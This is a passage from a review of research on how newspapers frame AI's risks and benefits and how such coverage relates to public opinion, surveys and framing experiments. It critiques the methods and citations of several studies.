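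Zai and colleagues also cite the paper to support their prediction that progress would be the leading frame, and again when they find that it is. The 2019 study had no progress frame. Its closest category was a type of benefit, "improving human life or well-being", which was common. But the new frame also includes criminal misuse and privacy problems, which the 2019 study counted as risks, so a large progress frame does not confirm anything that Chuan and colleagues measured. Zai and colleagues are also inconsistent about where these risks belong, listing misuse and privacy as sources for "boon and bane" in their overview of the six frames but putting them under progress in the text.

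The prediction about ethics is better founded. Zai and colleagues expected ethics to play a minor role, and it did, at 8.6 percent. They also call it the least common of the six frames in both analyses, although their published counts include 588 ethics frames and only 301 public accountability frames (such as calls for regulation).

The discrepancy may be due to frames missing from the breakdown by speaker. The text of the study gives shares of 35.5, 16 and 13.1 percent for progress, uncertainty and economic consequences, all lower than those in the table above. Dividing the counts by these percentages gives a total of about 7,400 frames, some 560 more than the breakdown contains. If most of the missing frames were about public accountability, ethics would be the rarest frame. This would also explain why the conclusion calls public accountability a "considerable proportion" of the coverage,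 an odd description of 4.4 percent. But the published counts contradict the claim that ethics is the rarest frame, so it is safer to cite the study only as evidence that ethics is a minor one.

### One newspaper's effect on the balance

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined AI coverage from July 2021 to June 2022, a year in which it had dipped. They took 208 articles with AI as a central topic: 100 from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three graduate students coded the articles, and their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on the stricter Krippendorff's alpha.

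Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37 percent. The difference comes entirely from the Wall Street Journal, where benefits were more prominent in 58 articles and costs in 27. In the other two newspapers together, costs were more prominent in 50 articles and benefits in 37, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 2019 sample did not include the Wall Street Journal, but this result looks much like the 2019 pattern, in which business stories tended to emphasize benefits and the rest of the coverage did not.

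Vicsek and colleagues also offer a possible reason for that pattern. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 percent of articles that cited nobody with a stake. Some of this gap must come from the choice of story, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company that made the product. But business topics do not explain the whole gap, because university researchers developing the technology were also noticeably positive about their own work.

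AI's shortcomings were the most common drawback, appearing in 53 percent of the articles. Only five articles mentioned fears of massive job losses, although job loss had been one of the leading risks in the 2019 study. Few articles mentioned threats to humanity's existence, and the term "superintelligence" was almost absent. Vicsek and colleagues found little hype and somewhat more disappointment that AI had not lived up to earlier promises. ChatGPT was released five months after the last article in their sample, so the findings describe a mood that soon changed.

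They cite the 2019 paper accurately, but only in a list of earlier research. The connection may be closer than this suggests, because several of their categories, such as "shortcomings", "improving human life and well-being" and "run-away train", have almost the same names as the 2019 ones. Chuan and colleagues had themselves cited a 2011 study by Vicsek on the importance of risks and benefits in news coverage.

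João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI from June 2020 to September 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch, in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a summary of their article in the journal Digital Journalism, they too reject the idea that journalists simply hyped AI. They found that the newspapers presented AI as certain to transform society whatever anyone did, though nobody knew how. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. Categories of risk and benefit would not capture this sense of inevitability, since an article can present AI as unstoppable whether its tone is hopeful or fearful.

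### The same sentence in different categories

The results of these studies are hard to combine because the studies classify the same material differently. For example, only some of them count a sentence about a chatbot making mistakes as unfavorable to AI.

| Study | Technical shortcomings | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | A risk | A topic, with ethical concerns also counted as a risk |
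| Cools and colleagues | A dystopian frame | A neutral frame |
| Zai and colleagues | A frame with no position | A frame with no position |
| Vicsek and colleagues | A cost | A cost |

*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It gives researchers four broad categories for news about any new technology: how the technology is understood, how new it appears, what using it is like, and how it is evaluated. Researchers still find the specific frames by reading the articles, but sort them into these categories so that others can compare them. In a test on British news about big data and generative AI, some frames, such as "Revolutionary", appeared for both technologies, while others appeared for only one, such as "Human-Like" for generative AI.

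Shared headings would make it easier to see which parts of two studies are comparable. Coders would still have to decide whether a story about a chatbot's mistakes is negative, and that decision heavily affects how far favourable coverage appears to outnumber negative coverage.

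## Evidence on how coverage relates to public views of AI risk

Chuan and colleagues are inconsistent about whether news coverage changes what people think of AI. Early in the paper they say they do not assume that it does, only that the media may influence attitudes while a technology is new and people are unsure about it. They then cite earlier work that treats coverage of risks and benefits as "a crucial variable that drives public perception", and in their conclusion they state as fact that "news media influence people's attitudes". They therefore ask newspapers to discuss AI's risks and benefits in more depth and more concretely.

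Their data cannot show whether coverage changes public views of AI, because they coded articles and did not survey readers. An article can change someone's opinion of AI only if that person comes across it, takes in its perspective and then thinks differently because of it. One piece of evidence they cite is Nelkin's 1987 observation that people consumed less of a product based on a controversial technology after the press covered the controversy. The coverage may have caused the fall, but people may also have been reacting to whatever started the controversy.

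Chuan, Tsai and Cho's advice to newspapers could have some value even if it didn't change average opinion, because more concrete reporting could help readers judge AI for themselves. But anyone who uses the 2019 results to explain public views of AI risk needs evidence about people as well as articles.

### Matching trends on Reddit

Fast and Horvitz treated New York Times articles as a sign of public opinion rather than a cause of it. To check this, they looked at whether concern about losing control of AI, which had grown in the newspaper's articles, had also grown on Reddit.

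They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on New York Times paragraphs that their paid workers had labelled, so that it could identify text about losing control of AI from the words typical of it. They then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence", and counted a post only if the classifier's confidence score was at least 90 percent. In a hand-checked sample of 100 posts, precision was 0.8, so about one in five flagged posts was a false alarm. They do not report how many relevant posts the classifier missed.

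Loss of control became a more common subject on Reddit over these five years, as it had in the newspaper. Fast and Horvitz reasonably call this "some evidence" that their findings apply beyond the New York Times, but it does not show that the newspaper influenced anyone. The same events, such as Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, may have caused both increases. Reddit users also quote news articles, so the classifier may partly have been detecting journalists' words.

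People can also mention a fear without having it, so a post making fun of killer robots could count as much as one expressing worry about them.

### A worried public

The 2019 paper opens with a Pew Research Center (2017) survey in which 72 percent of American adults were worried about a future where robots and computers can do many human jobs, while 33 percent were enthusiastic. For algorithms that make hiring decisions, the figures were 67 and 22 percent. Newspapers in those years mentioned AI's benefits about as often as its risks, so the survey fits poorly with the idea that people simply absorb the tone of the news.

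However, the comparison is inexact because poll answers depend a good deal on the question. Pew's main question was about machines taking over human work rather than AI in general, and job loss was one of the risks that newspapers mentioned most. Americans had more balanced views of driverless vehicles and robot caregivers, according to a summary of the survey republished by the World Economic Forum (2017). Fast and Horvitz cite polls from 2015 and 2016 that found more optimism than pessimism about AI, along with growing existential fear and worry about jobs.

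Even if news coverage really is more hopeful than public opinion, it could still have influenced that opinion, because people might have been more worried without it.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
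| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ryazanov and colleagues found that AI news became more alarmed in tone at around the same time, and this may have alarmed the public. But ChatGPT also gave many people their first chance to use such a system, and to hear about it from friends and coworkers. National averages cannot separate these possible causes.

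They are also weak evidence of how people view catastrophic risk, since a person can be more concerned than excited because of AI's effect on school essays or electricity bills. Jobs are clearly one source of concern, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about AI taking jobs is rising.

### Following the same people over time

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) predicted, based partly on the 2019 paper, that if news about AI is mostly positive, people who follow more of it should become more supportive of AI.

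They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it. The change in support was about 0.3 points more positive among people who followed technology news nearly every day than among those who seldom did, after accounting for their politics, education, initial views of AI and other characteristics.

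Choi, Lee and colleagues also found, in a survey of 1,206 American adults, that those who got more information about AI from the media supported it more. But people who like AI could equally be looking for more information about it. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem, though they could not remove it, by surveying the same people twice and taking their earlier views into account. People with a growing interest in technology might both follow the news and become more supportive of AI, without either causing the other. Their survey also covered technology news in general, so it doesn't show which articles about AI, if any, these people read.

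Other results from the survey suggest that people's impressions of AI do not simply match the balance of news coverage. Brewer and colleagues coded 114 news stories from the same months for two frames. The "social progress" frame presents AI as solving problems and improving lives, and the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as a danger that could get out of control. Social progress appeared in 55 percent of the stories and Pandora's box in 33 percent. But when asked what first came to mind about AI, 13 percent of respondents gave a Pandora's box answer and 9 percent a social progress one. Another 11 percent mentioned science fiction, often the Terminator films.

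People who followed technology news more closely were more likely to give each of the two kinds of answer. The news may therefore give people both hopes and fears, even if its overall effect is to raise support. Conversation also seems to matter. Among keen viewers of science fiction, those who regularly talked about technology were nearly a point less supportive of AI than those who never did, after the same adjustments. This gap is large, but all the combinations of news, films and conversation that Brewer and colleagues tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

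Brewer and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as showing that social progress frames outnumber Pandora's box frames in AI news. The 2019 paper did not measure this, because Chuan and colleagues had no social progress category and used "Pandora's Box" only as a label for unforeseeable risks. The mistake matters little here, because the count of 114 stories supports the prediction much better than the small lead of benefits over risks in the 2019 sample does.

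### Experiments with sentences, articles and headlines

An experiment can show that a frame changes people's views, because researchers randomly assign who sees it. Lucy Obozintsev ran an early one for *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware that predates the 2019 paper. Obozintsev edited a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions into four versions. One emphasised social progress, one emphasised Pandora's box, one included both frames and one included neither.

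In March 2018, 176 students each received one version and answered questions about their emotions, how safe AI was, whether it would do more harm than good, and whether it might threaten human existence. The Pandora's box version did not make them significantly more worried about any of this. The only significant result was an interaction, in which students who read both frames together felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that an article is more believable about the benefits when it also describes the dangers. Chance is a simpler explanation, because Obozintsev tested three effects on each of about a dozen outcomes, and around two of those 36 tests should be significant even if the articles had no effect.

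The thesis is also only weak evidence that framing has no effect. Obozintsev did not check whether the students had read the article, and the Pandora's box version was fairly mild. It warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed, and that employers might monitor bored staff. Even so, most students who received either version described a threat to humanity when asked what AI made them think of. One answered "Robot apocalypse". They must have already had these ideas, and films are a likely source.

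Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the same two frames on a much larger group. They too cite the 2019 paper as having found these frames in the news, and they chose them partly for that reason. The participants were the same 1,936 people who took the first survey in the 2022 study, so the two papers are not independent.

Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read a sentence about AI improving lives, some read one saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both. On the scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 after the definition alone and 2.41 after the frightening sentence. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Obozintsev's experiment, with only about 44 students per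 version, was probably too small to detect an effect of that size.

Pictures had no clear effect by themselves but may have strengthened the effect of a matching sentence. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence appeared with images of murderous AIs from films, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with images of Alexa and Siri. These results don't directly measure belief in the danger, because a person could take the warning about humanity seriously and still want the government to fund AI research.

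Longer texts can have much larger effects. In an experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 American adults read either a short definition of AI or the definition plus a mock news article of just over 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. They rated AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the one on risks lowered it by 0.80. The article on risks also raised the importance people gave to government regulation of AI by 0.21 points. The researchers cite Chuan and colleagues, and Fast and Horvitz, only as background on what the news contains.

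These effects probably overstate what a real article would do. The mock articles discussed the same subjects as the questions, so people may partly have been repeating what they had just read. The survey also ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which removed inattentive people from the two article groups but not from the group that read only the definition. Comparing the two article groups largely avoids the problem of uneven removal. The gap between them was still about 1.2 points, so one-sided articles can clearly move opinion, at least for a few minutes after reading.

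The experiments most relevant to catastrophic risk do not use the 2019 paper. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments, which they ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent. Participants saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none.

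The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points and no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. In that experiment, the increase was about 6 percent of the five-point scale's range but only about 3 percent of the ten-point scale's, so the effect is probably real but modest.

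Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of AI companies argue. They found no consistent sign that it does. Existential headlines seemed to make immediate harms look less serious in the second experiment, but not in the larger third one. Participants thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. This resembles the 2019 finding that newspapers described job loss and privacy concretely and threats to human existence vaguely. However, people may find extinction less plausible regardless of how newspapers describe it.

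Chuan and colleagues' advice to report risks more concretely remains largely untested. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to testing it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as job loss and mental health problems. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. They aim to win public support, and the lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy organisation. Job loss also differs from human extinction in many ways besides concreteness. A better test would keep the risk the same, giving some readers a vague warning that AI might escape human control and others a step-by-step account of how that could happen.
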